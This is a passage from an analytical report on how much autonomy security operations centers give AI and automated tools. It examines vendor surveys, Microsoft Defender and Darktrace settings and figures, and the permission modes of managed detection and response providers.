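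Acting immediately is more attractive when the reviewer is imperfect, because waiting for approval then prevents only some of the wrong actions. If the reviewer stops a share *c* of the wrong actions, *c* × *D* replaces *D* in the rule. With *c* at 46%, the figure from the phishing trial, the threshold for disabling the payment account falls from 67% to 48%. It would fall further if the calculation included the real attacks that reviewers miss.

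Evidence from a working SOC also suggests that analysts don't automatically accept an AI's "malicious" verdicts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI companion for analysts, reports seven tickets on which the AI and the analyst flatly disagreed. In all seven, the AI labeled the ticket "malicious" in its draft and the analyst closed it as benign. Only one was a clear error by the AI, which had mistaken a reference link in the alert for evidence about the computer. The other six cases don't establish that the analysts were right to overrule the AI.

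People also review less carefully when disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably. The task wasn't security work, but a SOC could create the same problem by letting analysts approve an isolation with one click while requiring a written explanation to reject it.

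## How far the survey answers can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people describing their own organizations in surveys, most of which security vendors paid for. The published reports don't mention anyone checking the answers against the software. Some of the most striking figures cover only what organizations plan to do, and writers sometimes change what a figure means when they repeat it.

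### Executives and analysts disagree

In Darktrace's survey, 14% of respondents overall said AI can act independently in their SOC, but the share varied by job, with 18% of CISOs, 15% of IT managers, 9% of security architects and 9% of threat analysts saying so. The groups differed even more on whether AI only recommends actions, which 5% of CISOs and 27% of threat analysts said was the case.

Darktrace suggests that executives believe their organizations have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view. A few mistaken executives would be enough to produce the gap. If the analysts' 9% were correct and one in ten CISOs at the remaining organizations wrongly chose "High", the CISOs' figure would be 18% (9% + 0.1 × 91%).

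But the CISOs may be right. When software purges an email or isolates a laptop automatically, an analyst may never see the case, while the CISO may have approved the setting. Both groups could also be right if they mostly work at different organizations. If more of the CISOs than of the analysts came from large enterprises, where Lemon found the most automation, the CISOs would have more automation to report.

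Several other surveys compare senior and junior staff, though mostly on other subjects. Crowley compares practitioners with the 69 leaders in the 2026 SANS SOC Survey, and Bromiley does the same with 57 leaders in the SANS AI survey. Exabeam's survey covered 1,000 people, from analysts to CISOs. Swimlane's *The Perception Gap* (2026) is based on a survey of 500 IT and security decision-makers. *The Agentic SOC* (DeMattia and Gruber, 2026) reports on 300 people whom Omdia surveyed for Google, and Abnormal AI's *Human-Centered AI* compares analysts with security leaders.

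| Survey | Answer | More senior group | Less senior group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | AI in the SOC can act independently | 18% of CISOs | 9% of threat analysts |
| Crowley | Management pays close attention to SOC hiring and retention | 59% of leaders | 32% of practitioners |
| Bromiley | The organization has a formal AI risk management program | 50% of leaders | 36% of practitioners |
| Exabeam | AI has significantly improved productivity | 71% of executives | 22% of analysts |
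| Swimlane | Very confident in AI's outputs | 67% of top executives | 21% of managers |
| DeMattia and Gruber | Worried about lacking the skills to manage AI | 17% of SOC managers | 36% of analysts and engineers |
| Abnormal AI | Autonomous SOCs will soon be the norm | 75% of leaders | 80% of analysts |

Crowley's 27-point gap is more than four standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. He writes that the gap has appeared every year the question was asked, but SANS first gave leaders their own set of questions in 2026, so the earlier record may cover only practitioners. Leaders also have a reason to answer generously, since a CISO who rates management's attention to staffing is partly rating their own work. The question isn't about automation, but the result shows that leaders and practitioners can describe their workplaces very differently.

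Exabeam's survey comes closer to the subject. Overall, 29% of respondents trust AI to act on its own, compared with 10% of analysts.

Senior people aren't always more optimistic, though. Analysts in the Abnormal AI survey were at least as likely as leaders to expect autonomous SOCs. Omdia's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026), a study for Rapid7, found executives 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about AI governance. In the SANS AI survey, 11% of the practitioners using AI called it mission-critical, but only one leader did. Judging by the leaders' other answers, few if any of them chose "fully autonomous", compared with 7% of practitioners. This is weak evidence, because only about 43 of the leaders work at organizations using AI and about three would have chosen it at the practitioners' rate, but it points the opposite way from Darktrace's result.

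The mix of jobs in a sample can therefore change its headline figure substantially. A survey like Darktrace's could have reported anything from 9% to 18% depending on whom it reached. Many of the vendor surveys reach mainly senior people. Torq surveyed only CISOs and SOC leaders. In Omdia's study for Rapid7, 41% of respondents were chief security officers or CISOs, and only 3%, or about 15 people, were threat hunters or incident responders. Swimlane describes its results as a gap between executives and frontline teams, but all its respondents were decision-makers, and the "frontline" figures in its announcement come from managers. If analysts generally trust AI less, as Exabeam found, these surveys overstate how much people in a typical SOC trust it. They may also overstate what the software is allowed to do, depending on whether CISOs or analysts know the settings better.

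### Sponsors can sell with high and low figures

Darktrace, Exabeam, Prophet Security, Swimlane, Tines and Torq all sell automation or AI for the SOC. SANS's surveys have sponsors too, including the security companies Horizon3.ai (2026 SOC survey) and Backslash (AI survey). SANS also sells courses. Crowley's report lists a lack of skilled staff as the top operational challenge and ends with an advertisement for SANS training.

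Sponsors may prefer high figures because they make buyers who haven't automated feel left behind. Mitra, for example, cites the figure that 65% of organizations have agentic AI to argue that the autonomous SOC is already real.

Unfavorable figures about AI are just as useful to a seller if they describe a problem that its product solves. Torq reports that 92% of leaders name at least one barrier to trusting AI, and that 46% would gain the most confidence from seeing how it reaches its conclusions. It then presents explainability as the basis of its own platform. Exabeam reports that only 22% of analysts see productivity gains from AI. In the same announcement, its chief AI and product officer blames tools that need constant supervision and recommends agentic AI, which acts without waiting for instructions. Darktrace's 14% can serve the same purpose, because a low figure for autonomy suggests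 a large market for AI that people can trust to act.

Sponsors also choose the questions. In Tines' *Voice of Security 2026* (2026), 92% of respondents said that an "intelligent workflow platform" would be very or extremely valuable. Tines' press release for the survey, Tines (2026), uses the same phrase to describe the company. Few people would call such a platform useless, so the 92% is weak evidence of what security teams lack.

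Even so, a sponsor's interest doesn't explain every odd result. In a study for Google, DeMattia and Gruber found 31% of organizations using agentic AI in production, while Mitra reports 65% in a study for Splunk. Omdia conducted both studies, and both sponsors sell software to SOCs, so the gap more likely comes from the questions, the samples or the dates. The answer in the Google study specified production use, which would exclude pilots.

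Sponsors can profit from either kind of result, so readers can't correct for sponsorship by taking a few points off every figure. The question's wording and answer options are a better guide to how much a sponsor shaped the result, but vendors often publish neither.

### Plans have outrun results before

In the Tines survey covered by Cybersecurity Dive, 91% of respondents plan to increase AI's autonomy in 2027. Any increase counts, so the figure would include a team that has AI summarize alerts this year and plans to have it recommend actions next year, without letting software contain threats.

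Omdia's study for Splunk, *The Dream Is Real*, contains a bolder forecast. Mitra writes that 56% of organizations believe they *can achieve* a fully autonomous SOC within three years, while the study's download page states that 56% *expect* one. These claims differ because a manager may think full autonomy is possible without intending to allow it. A fully autonomous SOC would be a large change from Kohgadai's survey, in which nobody gave AI full unsupervised autonomy.

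It is hard to tell whether organizations met the automation targets they reported in earlier surveys. In the 2024 SANS Institute survey, about four in five organizations aimed to automate at least half of their incident response, assuming the two groups it reports (45% and 35%) don't overlap. SANS's summary gives no deadline for this target, and none of the later surveys described here measures what share of incident response is automated.

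Lemon's surveys show no progress between 2024 and 2025, but they could have missed some, because an organization that went from automating a fifth of its response to three-fifths would have answered "partially" both times. ExtraHop's finding that 68% of detections still need a person suggests that many organizations still automate less than half of their response, although a detection isn't the same as an incident. Breach response topped the automation plans in the Palo Alto Networks survey of about 2022, but SANS still described it as a priority for the future in 2024.

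SANS has a better record of plans and outcomes for a different change, the move to cloud-based SOC services. In the 2025 survey, Crowley found that 24.2% of respondents used them and 29.0% expected to within 12 months. A year later, the share using them was still 24%, while the share expecting to use them within another 12 months rose to 34%. With about 450 respondents a year, one 5-point shortfall could be due to chance. But Crowley reports that planned moves have exceeded actual ones for three surveys in a row, which chance is less likely to explain. He attributes the shortfall to unresolved questions about which country's rules apply to the data, who will run the new tools, and how they will connect to older systems.

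Letting AI act alone could be easier than moving a SOC to the cloud, because an administrator can remove an approval step without moving any data. Organizations also seem to have carried out their plans to adopt AI more often than their plans to adopt the cloud. Bromiley reports that active use of AI in cybersecurity rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. In 2025, 9% had no plans to adopt it, so at most 41% were planning to or undecided. If the two samples are comparable, about two-thirds of that group started using AI within a year.

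However, a team can adopt AI without trusting it to disable an account. The 91% in the Tines survey is a believable forecast that AI will do somewhat more in 2027, but it is poor evidence that AI will isolate computers or disable accounts on its own. That would need the kind of agreement with the rest of the business that Tines itself finds missing.

### How 63% with complaints became 37% with trust

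Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* cites the finding that 63% of practitioners report significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, and concludes from it that only 37% trust AI.

The remaining 37% didn't report significant shortcomings. Some of them may still not trust AI, because they noticed minor shortcomings or haven't used it enough to find any. People who do report significant shortcomings can still trust AI with part of the work. For example, a SOC may know that its AI misses new kinds of attack and still let it remove copies of a known phishing email.

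SANS also asked about confidence directly, and the answers contradict Swimlane's conclusion. In Bromiley's report, 49% were confident in AI's decisions about classifying threats without human interaction, which is more than the 37% who did not report significant shortcomings. Only 7% chose "none applicable" from the list of areas. If the other 93% each picked at least one area, and the same people answered both questions, then at least 56% (63 + 93 − 100) reported significant shortcomings and were also confident in AI deciding something without a person.

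The share who are confident in AI's decisions about incident response is also 37%, but this is a coincidence, since Swimlane calculated its 37% by subtraction from a different question. Swimlane adds that its figure closely tracks the 39% who use AI for automated incident response, but the two figures may not describe the same people.

Reported AI shortcomings rose from 45% to 63% in a year, but trust in AI may not have fallen. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in Bromiley's report, thinks teams are now running AI at a scale where its problems show. Teams that give AI more work because they trust it more will also see more of its mistakes.

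Swimlane draws a similarly unsupported conclusion when it writes that nearly half of organizations that adopt AI never reach mature use. The SANS survey found that 54% of AI users were in a pilot or early production in 2026. Many had probably started within the previous year, so the survey can't show that they will never get further.

Other retellings omit limits on who was surveyed. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that 78% of organizations now use AI in their cybersecurity strategy. SANS's own report uses similar wording, but its sample included only organizations that were implementing AI or planning to. A manager who compares their company with the 78% figure is therefore comparing it only with organizations that had already decided in favor of AI.

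### What would make better evidence

Publishing the individual responses would let outsiders check some of these problems. SANS has done this for earlier SOC surveys. Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey* offered the de-identified responses for 2023 and the code for analyzing them. SANS Institute's *2024 SOC-Survey Sanitized Data* (2024) and *2025 SOC-Survey Sanitized Data* (2025) contain the same for the next two years.

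In late July 2026, the public folder, *2026 SOC-Survey Sanitized Data* (2026), held the analysis code but not the responses. The name of a placeholder gave 29 September 2026 as the date for the data. If SANS kept to that date, researchers can now compare how the 86 SOC analysts and the 67 SOC managers and directors answered questions on topics such as the use of AI. The data are unlikely to settle which containment actions run without approval, because Crowley's report does not indicate that SANS asked about this.

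A trend is easier to interpret when a survey repeats a question in the same words. ThreatQuotient reports that the share of respondents who don't trust the outcomes of automated security processes fell from 31% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. This is better evidence about trust than Swimlane's subtraction, though it covers automation in general and different people may have answered each year. Surveying the same organizations again would be better still. For example, Tines could ask its 70 respondents at the end of 2027 which actions their AI had started taking without approval. The answers would show how many of the 91% had carried out their plans and what they had meant by autonomy.

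The most useful check would compare survey answers with the systems they describe. An EDR vendor could ask a CISO and an analyst at each of 200 customers whether its software isolates laptops without approval, then read the setting and the action log with the customer's permission. That would show how often CISOs and analysts each wrongly answer "yes" or "no". The question would have to name the vendor's product, since a customer with the setting off may truthfully answer "yes" if another company's software isolates its laptops.

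## Product settings, defaults and vendor figures on opt-in

A security product's settings specify which actions it may take without approval. They are far more detailed than survey answers and do not depend on a CISO's memory. Microsoft Defender is a useful example because Microsoft documents what the software does after each kind of verdict.

### One alert in Microsoft Defender

If an employee of the freight company opens a bad attachment and Defender for Endpoint raises an alert about her laptop, an automated investigation starts immediately. According to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on a Microsoft blog, the investigation begins with the items named in the alert and moves on to related files, processes, services and registry keys (entries in the Windows settings store). Each item gets a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threats found, so one alert can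 lead to several actions.

If the verdict is "no threats found", the software does nothing. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the automation level, which administrators set for each device group (a set of computers they define). Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five levels. The table shows what the software would do at each level with files found on the laptop, based on that list and on Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*.

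| Automation level | Malicious file in Downloads | Malicious file in Documents | Malicious file in the Windows folder | Suspicious file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Runs | Runs | Runs | Waits |
| Semi, approval for core folders | Runs | Runs | Waits | Waits |
| Semi, approval for non-temp folders | Runs | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Semi, approval for all folders | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits |
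| No automated response | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation |

The middle levels reflect the cost of a mistake, since quarantining part of Windows can stop the computer from working.

An action that needs approval waits in a queue called the Action center, where an analyst approves or rejects it. After seven days it times out, which has the same effect as a rejection. A SOC as slow as Capita's, which took 58 hours, would still find the action in the queue, but the file would have stayed on the laptop until then. If the laptop is switched off when the analyst approves the action, the software holds it until the laptop is available again.

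Even under Microsoft's "Full" automation setting, suspicious items wait for a person. Microsoft lists only six actions that can follow an automated investigation: quarantining a file, removing a registry key, killing a process, stopping a service, disabling a driver and removing a scheduled task. An administrator can undo all of them except killing a process. Host isolation and account disabling are not on the list, so a company whose analysts isolate every computer by hand could set every device group to "Full" and truthfully say in a survey that its response is fully automated.

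### Containment, accounts and email

Defender also has a separate function, automatic attack disruption, that can cut off devices and disable accounts during what Microsoft calls sophisticated, high-impact attacks. According to Microsoft, it needs no manual approval even in device groups set to "Semi". Only the "No automated response" automation level excludes a device group from it, and Microsoft advises using that level for only a few devices.

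Under "Semi, approval for all folders", Defender needs approval to quarantine a file but may cut off the whole computer without it. An administrator who chooses this setting may mistakenly believe that every action now needs approval. Defender's behavior reverses the order in which organizations are usually said to automate actions, but it can still make sense under the rule described earlier, because waiting does much more harm during a fast, serious attack than when one bad file is sitting in a folder.

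Attack disruption also depends on what else the customer has installed. For example, disabling an account on the company's own network requires a Defender for Identity sensor on the domain controller, the server that manages those accounts. Microsoft also warns that other automation can interfere. For instance, a script that regularly checks that all current employees have working accounts could re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled.

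Microsoft states that remediation is automatic for accounts that an investigation finds to be compromised, and it mentions no condition about automation levels. It lists disabling the user, resetting the password and confirming the user as compromised as account actions, but doesn't specify which will follow a given verdict.

Removing malicious email, by contrast, requires approval by default. When an investigation finds a malicious file or link, the software groups all messages containing that file or link into a cluster and proposes removing them. Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* explains that administrators can opt in to automatic removal, separately for file-based and link-based clusters. In December 2025, Microsoft began adding a third option, for clusters of similar messages, which is also off by default. The software soft-deletes the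 messages, so an administrator can restore them while the mailbox retains deleted items. Clusters of more than 10,000 messages still require approval, which limits the damage from a faulty verdict, much as a cap on isolations per hour does.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about automatic remediation. In May 2026, its general description of email investigations still stated that Microsoft's software takes no remediation action automatically, which is true only for customers who have not opted in. A security manager who had read only that page could give a wrong survey answer about a setting that a colleague had switched on.

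Zero-hour auto purge needs no approval, so it might remove one phishing email within minutes while another at the same company, found later by an investigation, waits for an analyst's approval.

The next table summarizes what happens for a new customer who has the relevant products and has changed no settings.

| Action | Default | How a customer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a malicious file | Runs | Set a lower automation level |
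| Quarantine a suspicious file | Waits | No level makes it automatic |
| Isolate a device by hand | An analyst starts it | Not applicable |
| Contain a device through attack disruption | Runs | Set its group to "No automated response" |
| Act on a compromised account | Runs | Automation levels don't appear to affect it |
| Remove malicious email found by an investigation | Waits | Opt in for each type of cluster |

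These defaults match the usual order for files but not for email and accounts. However, they reflect Microsoft's judgment rather than its customers', and many customers probably never change them.

### Approval in Trend Micro and Elastic

Customers of Trend Micro's managed service can require manual approval for most response actions, but three work only with automatic approval turned on: collecting evidence from a computer, querying it with the osquery tool, and scanning it with YARA rules, which describe patterns found in malware. All three only gather information, so a customer could have automatic approval on without allowing any autonomous containment.

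Some limits in Trend Micro's products are unrelated to approval. The company says its platform, Trend Vision One, can't disable an account with the Administrator role in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. Adding an address to the block list doesn't end open connections, so to cut off an intruder who is already connected, the customer also has to trigger a separate action that terminates the process.

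Elastic, which sells search and security software, has customers automate responses by detection rule instead of by computer. Its *Automated response actions* describes how a customer attaches an action to a rule, so that the action runs whenever an event on a computer matches the rule. The action can isolate the computer, kill or suspend a process, or run a script. Elastic warns that automatic isolation can disrupt legitimate users or block critical business processes. The person who sets it up needs permission both to create rules and to isolate computers.

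Attaching isolation to individual detection rules lets a company isolate computers automatically when a reliable ransomware rule fires, but not when a noisier rule reports an unusual program. It also makes a yes-or-no survey question harder to interpret, because a company that isolates computers under one of its 200 rules would answer yes, as would a company that does so under 150 of them.

### Enabled by default or chosen

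In Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the default automation level for customers who haven't defined any device groups depends on the age of their tenant (their separate area of Microsoft's cloud). The default is "Full" for tenants dating from 16 August 2020 or later, and was "Semi, approval for all folders" for older ones. Two companies that joined on either side of that date could therefore have different settings without either having chosen them.

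Microsoft also changed the level for some existing customers. In January 2021, israelcohen announced that from 16 February Microsoft would automatically move tenants that had opted in to public previews from "Semi" to "Full", unless their device groups already specified a level. These customers had agreed to try new features, but not necessarily to let software quarantine files without approval. They could change the level back, but a CISO who missed the announcement might have continued to report in surveys that an analyst approved every action.

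The post gives three reasons for the new default: more accurate malware detection, the option to undo actions, and improvements to the investigation system. It also describes some customers as "left with the default" of "Semi" and at high risk because their actions waited so long for approval. If this is right, much of the apparent caution among older customers came from never changing the default setting.

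A default can greatly affect how many customers have full automation on. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, of whom 300 joined when the default was approval and 700 joined after it became full automation. One in ten customers in each group later switches to the other setting. Full automation is then on for 30 of the older customers and 630 of the newer ones, or 66% of the total, but only those 30 older customers switched it on themselves. If the default had stayed at approval and one in ten customers had still switched, full automation would be on for 10% of customers.

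Some of the other 630 may have looked at the setting and decided to keep it, but the setting alone doesn't show which ones did. In Defender for Business, Microsoft's version for smaller companies, Microsoft fixes the level at "Full" for every device. Including those customers in an adoption rate would raise it without showing what they prefer.

Microsoft has removed the switch that turned on automated investigation in Defender for Endpoint and now enables it for everyone. Administrators who don't want it have to set their device groups to "No automated response".

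An "on" setting is better evidence of a decision when the default is off. Somebody must have opted in to Microsoft's automatic removal of clusters of similar emails, or attached isolation to an Elastic rule. But an "off" setting is ambiguous, since the administrator may have rejected the option or may not know about it. Microsoft's cluster option is only about a year old, so many customers who would be happy to use it may not have found it yet.

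Vendors also handle existing customers differently. When Abnormal AI, which sells email security software, expanded its settings for removing attack, borderline and spam messages, it left every customer's current configuration unchanged. This approach preserves both the settings customers chose and the old defaults they never chose. If Microsoft and Abnormal AI both published the share of customers with automatic removal on, any difference might partly reflect these policies.

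### Microsoft's 40 percent

The best-known figure comparing Microsoft's automation levels comes from the same January 2021 announcement, in which israelcohen wrote that organizations with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed over the previous year than those with lower levels.

The 40% figure refers to malware samples, so it doesn't show what share of customers use full automation. Microsoft's documentation repeated it in 2024, still attributing it to data from "the past year", although it must date from 2020 or early 2021.

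The comparison may still show that approval steps leave malware in place. If both groups faced the same amount of malware and full automation removed all of it, customers with lower automation levels removed 71% (1 ÷ 1.4) and left 29%. Some of the difference would come from pending actions that timed out, and some from customers with no automated response. But customers with full automation may have faced more malware because they had more computers or attracted more attacks, and Microsoft doesn't mention adjusting for either. From August 2020, newer customers were also more likely to have full automation by default, so the groups may have differed in how long they had been customers.

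The same post mentions thousands of cases in which organizations with full automation contained threats. Readers can't calculate a rate from that total without knowing how many such organizations there were, or in how many cases automation failed or disrupted legitimate work.

### Darktrace's customers and products

Darktrace was listed on the London Stock Exchange in May 2021 and published detailed figures about its customers. Its product Antigena can interrupt attacks autonomously, or customers can run it in human confirmation mode, where an operator must approve each action. Published data on how many customers use each mode would be a nearly ideal measure of the opt-in rate for autonomous action.

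The main measures in Darktrace's *Annual Report 2021* cover revenue, costs, customer numbers and renewals, but not which mode customers use. The operating measures in its *Half-Year Results* for the six months to December 2023 are similar, and include recurring revenue and a total of 9,232 customers. This is understandable because investors mainly want to know what customers pay, and a customer in confirmation mode may pay as much as one that lets Antigena act alone.

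Darktrace's *Leading Autonomous Cyber AI* (2021), a registration document for its listing, reports that 81% of customers used two or more products at the end of 2020, up from 27% in June 2018. According to Darktrace, 62.2% of its 5,605 customers had three or more of its ten products by June 2021, and 39.2% had four or more.

These percentages do count customers, but they don't show how many had Antigena, since Darktrace also sold products that only detect or investigate attacks. Even a figure for Antigena alone would set only an upper limit on the share using it autonomously, because a customer could have Antigena without autonomous response. In an account published by Darktrace, AAA Washington, a US motoring organization that describes itself as naturally risk-averse, says it first set Antigena up this way, in confirmation mode, to see which actions the software recommended and how accurate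 they were.

### From actions to customers

When Darktrace announced in 2021 that it planned to go public, it said that it protected over 4,700 organizations and that its AI responded to an attack every second without human intervention. At its annual meeting that November, Darktrace (2021) said that it had over 5,900 customers and that Antigena stopped an attack somewhere in the world every minute.

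One response per second is 86,400 a day, or about 18 for each customer. One attack stopped per minute is 1,440 a day, or about one for each customer every four days. The second rate is 60 times lower, even though Darktrace had gained customers by then. The two figures most likely measure different things. Antigena may respond many times during one attack, and many of its responses may be to activity that turns out not to be an attack. The November statement also doesn't mention human intervention, so it could include actions that an operator confirmed.

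Even a precise count of autonomous actions wouldn't give the opt-in rate. If *C* is the number of customers, *r* the share that allow autonomous action, and *a* the average number of actions per day at each of those customers, the total number of actions per day is:

*N* = *C* × *r* × *a*

Darktrace's November figures give 1,440 autonomous actions a day across 5,900 customers, or about 0.24 per customer. That average could mean that every customer allowed autonomous action, or that only 10% did and each of those saw an average of 2.4 actions a day. Both are plausible, and the count alone is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. The total could also double in a year because attackers were busier, even if no customer changed a setting.

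The share of actions that are autonomous can also mislead, because it can be much higher than the share of customers who allow autonomous action. Darktrace's chief executive wrote in the 2021 annual report that in the vast majority of cases, people learn only afterwards that the software has stopped a threat. That could be true even if most customers used confirmation mode. Suppose 20 customers let the software act alone and it takes 10 actions a day at each, while 80 require confirmation and approve one action a day each. Then 200 of the 280 daily actions (71%) are autonomous, but only 20% of customers allow them.

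Abnormal AI's figures have a similar problem. The company advertises that 5,000 organizations trust it and that its software automatically resolves more than 90% of the emails users report. The 90% is a share of reported emails, and resolving one may just mean telling the employee that it is harmless. In Bono's sample from Microsoft, only about 12% of reported emails were malicious, so software could resolve nearly 90% of a similar set without removing any.

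The company also says that its software removes every copy of a confirmed malicious email and locks compromised accounts within seconds. Elsewhere, Abnormal AI writes that the product "can be configured" to investigate, decide and remediate on its own, but this doesn't show how many of the 5,000 organizations have configured it that way. *Introducing Abnormal’s Biggest Product Release Yet* (Reiser, 2025) reports that over 75% of customers had stopped using a separate email gateway from another company. Dropping the gateway, which filters incoming messages, suggests that customers trust Abnormal AI's detection, but they could still review removals by hand.

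| Source | Figure | Date | What it counts | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| israelcohen | 40% more malware removed with full automation | January 2021 | Malware samples | Customers with lower automation levels |
| Darktrace | 81% use two or more products | December 2020 | Customers | All customers, over 4,600 |
| Darktrace | 62.2% have three or more products | June 2021 | Customers | All 5,605 customers |
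| Darktrace | One response every second | 2021 | Actions | No denominator |
| Darktrace | One attack stopped every minute | November 2021 | Attacks | No denominator |
| Abnormal AI | More than 90% resolved automatically | Undated | Emails | Emails reported by users |
| Reiser | Over 75% have dropped a separate gateway | April 2025 | Customers | All customers |

None of these figures is an opt-in rate for a response action. The table covers only three vendors, and others, such as CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, may have published figures closer to one. Without such a rate, readers cannot tell from vendor data whether Darktrace's survey figure of 14% or Kohgadai's 43% is closer to the settings organizations actually use.

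A vendor that did publish a rate would also have to choose whether to count computers or companies. If the freight company set its 800 laptops to "Full" and its 60 servers to "Semi", full automation would cover 93% of its computers. The company would count as an adopter if the vendor required full automation on at least one device group, but not if the vendor required it on every group.

The best evidence of what Microsoft's customers want would be how many switched away from their default in each direction. An older customer that switched from "Semi" to "Full" had decided to trust the software, and a newer one that switched from "Full" to "Semi" had decided not to, perhaps after a false positive. The total number with full automation is less informative because most of those customers may never have opened the settings page.

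## What customers let managed security services do without asking

A company can let its MDR provider act without asking and still have a person, an analyst at the provider, approve every action. If the freight company has authorized isolation in advance and malware starts running on one of its laptops at 3 a.m., an analyst can isolate the laptop from the network without phoning anyone. With some providers, however, the same permission also lets software act before any analyst has looked at the case.

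### Secureworks: permission for each kind of action

According to Secureworks' *Proactive Response Actions Overview*, analysts on the company's Taegis service normally need the customer's explicit permission to isolate a host, block an IP address, disable a user or end a user's sessions. Customers who switch on Proactive Response let Secureworks isolate hosts, block addresses and disable users without contacting them first. They can also authorize three actions through playbooks: forcing a password reset in Entra ID, disabling an Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key, and disabling a user's AWS multi-factor authentication device.

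The permission applies only to threats that Secureworks considers critical, and only after an analyst has examined the case. The company's examples of critical threats are an intruder typing commands live, gaining higher privileges, or successfully moving to other machines; a ransomware outbreak; theft of data or stored credentials; and activity from a web shell (a hidden page that lets an attacker control a server). The list isn't exhaustive, so the customer authorizes a kind of action and lets Secureworks judge when a threat is serious enough to use it.

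This division of work fits the rule described earlier. The analyst can usually better estimate *p*, the chance that the alert is right, while the customer knows more about *D*, the harm a wrong action would do. Customers can use that knowledge to write filters that limit which computers and users the service can act on. If they write none, the service can act on every relevant computer and user, including critical machines such as the payroll server.

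### Expel: analysts decide, software carries out

Expel's *About Auto Remediations* explains that the company automates "the remediation action itself but not the decision to remediate". Customers enable each action separately. *How Expel does automated security remediation* (Zafar and Duffy, 2022) described four actions that customers could approve in advance. The table combines that account with Expel's current documentation.

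| Action | What the analyst does | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Host containment | Confirms the threat and triggers the containment | Raises the alert, checks the customer's permissions and cuts the computer off |
| Account disablement | Decides on it and adds the action to the incident | Disables the account and logs the user out |
| Blocking a known bad file | Identifies the file's hash, a kind of fingerprint | Checks the customer's "never block" list and adds the hash to the EDR tool's block list |
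| Email removal | Identifies the malicious email | Checks for exempt inboxes and removes the message |

Expel illustrates host containment with an attack on a customer's servers. The EDR software detected failed logins from server A to two other servers, then a successful connection to one of them. An analyst confirmed that an intruder was moving through the network and checked in Expel's platform that the customer had approved isolation for server A's group in this situation. The analyst then triggered the containment, and the EDR software on server A cut the server's connections.

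Expel's analysts can start these actions only after declaring an incident, except for phishing, where an open investigation is enough. If a customer has exempted an item, or Expel can't complete the action, the job goes to the customer's own team.

### Permission modes at other providers

Sophos, which now owns Secureworks, has customers of its own MDR service choose a mode. Under the contract terms in Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, revised on 9 October 2026, Sophos may act in Authorize mode and tell the customer afterwards. In Collaborate mode, Sophos needs written consent to contain a threat, though it may collect evidence without asking. Customers in this mode can opt to have Sophos switch to Authorize if none of their contacts responds after reasonable attempts to reach them. In Notify Only mode, Sophos investigates and advises, and the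 customer must contain the threat.

The option under Collaborate lets the service act if the customer doesn't respond. Tines warned against assuming that silence means permission, but here the customer has agreed to it beforehand. Similarly, customers of an older version of Rapid7's service could cancel a containment through Slack before it ran but didn't have to approve it. In Microsoft's Action center, by contrast, an unanswered request eventually counts as a rejection.

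In Authorize mode, the terms allow Sophos to perform response actions by hand or through automated systems, and no mode authorizes only the analysts. Sophos (2026) reserves high-stakes decisions for analysts and lets AI handle high-volume, well-bounded work under their supervision, but Sophos decides which cases belong in each group. A customer that trusts analysts but not unattended software would have to choose Collaborate and accept the delay.

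That delay can be long. For customers on its higher tier, Sophos commits to responding to 90% of high-severity and critical cases within 60 minutes of classifying them, but contacting the customer counts as a response. The customer agrees to make reasonable efforts to acknowledge that contact within 60 minutes. Sophos and the customer could both meet these times while an infected computer stayed connected for two hours, about four times the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports.

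Red Canary's service, now called Zscaler MDR, automatically isolates the computer before engineers review the case. Red Canary's *Active Remediation FAQ* states that automation contains high-severity threats at any hour and medium-severity threats outside business hours (6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain Time on weekdays). Those off-hours make up 108 of the 168 hours in an ordinary week. Red Canary's *Active Remediation Automation* explains that isolating first limits the spread of malware and gives engineers time to log in and investigate. The isolation starts when Red Canary publishes a threat, but the company doesn't specify there whether an analyst has confirmed the threat by then.

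Rapid7 offers an optional service called Active Response, in which its analysts can isolate computers and disable user accounts after validating a threat. Rapid7 evidently expects some customers to let outside analysts take these actions, which organizations supposedly automate last.

Palo Alto Networks has the most detailed permissions of these providers. According to *Configure actions permissions*, customers of its Unit 42 service choose "Yes", "No" or "Inform" for each of eight actions, separately for servers and workstations. For example, a customer could choose "Yes" for isolating workstations and "Inform" for isolating servers. The label "Inform" is confusing because it means that the team must get approval before acting, rather than act and then tell the customer.

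Kaspersky's analysts recommend a response, and if the customer approves it, software on the affected computers carries it out automatically, according to the company's *Anatomy of a Cyber World* (2026).

| Provider and setting | Asks the customer first? | Who or what decides to isolate a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Secureworks, Proactive Response off | Yes | Customer, at an analyst's request |
| Secureworks, Proactive Response on | No | Analyst |
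| Expel, auto remediation on | No | Analyst |
| Rapid7, Active Response on | No | Analyst |
| Sophos, Collaborate | Yes | Customer |
| Sophos, Authorize | No | Analyst or software |
| Red Canary, computer enrolled | No | Software, with review by engineers afterwards |
| Kaspersky | Yes | Customer, at an analyst's recommendation |

An Expel customer and a Red Canary customer could both truthfully say that their provider isolates computers without asking, but only the Red Canary customer has clearly agreed to let software do so before engineers review the case.

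### Servers, executives and service accounts

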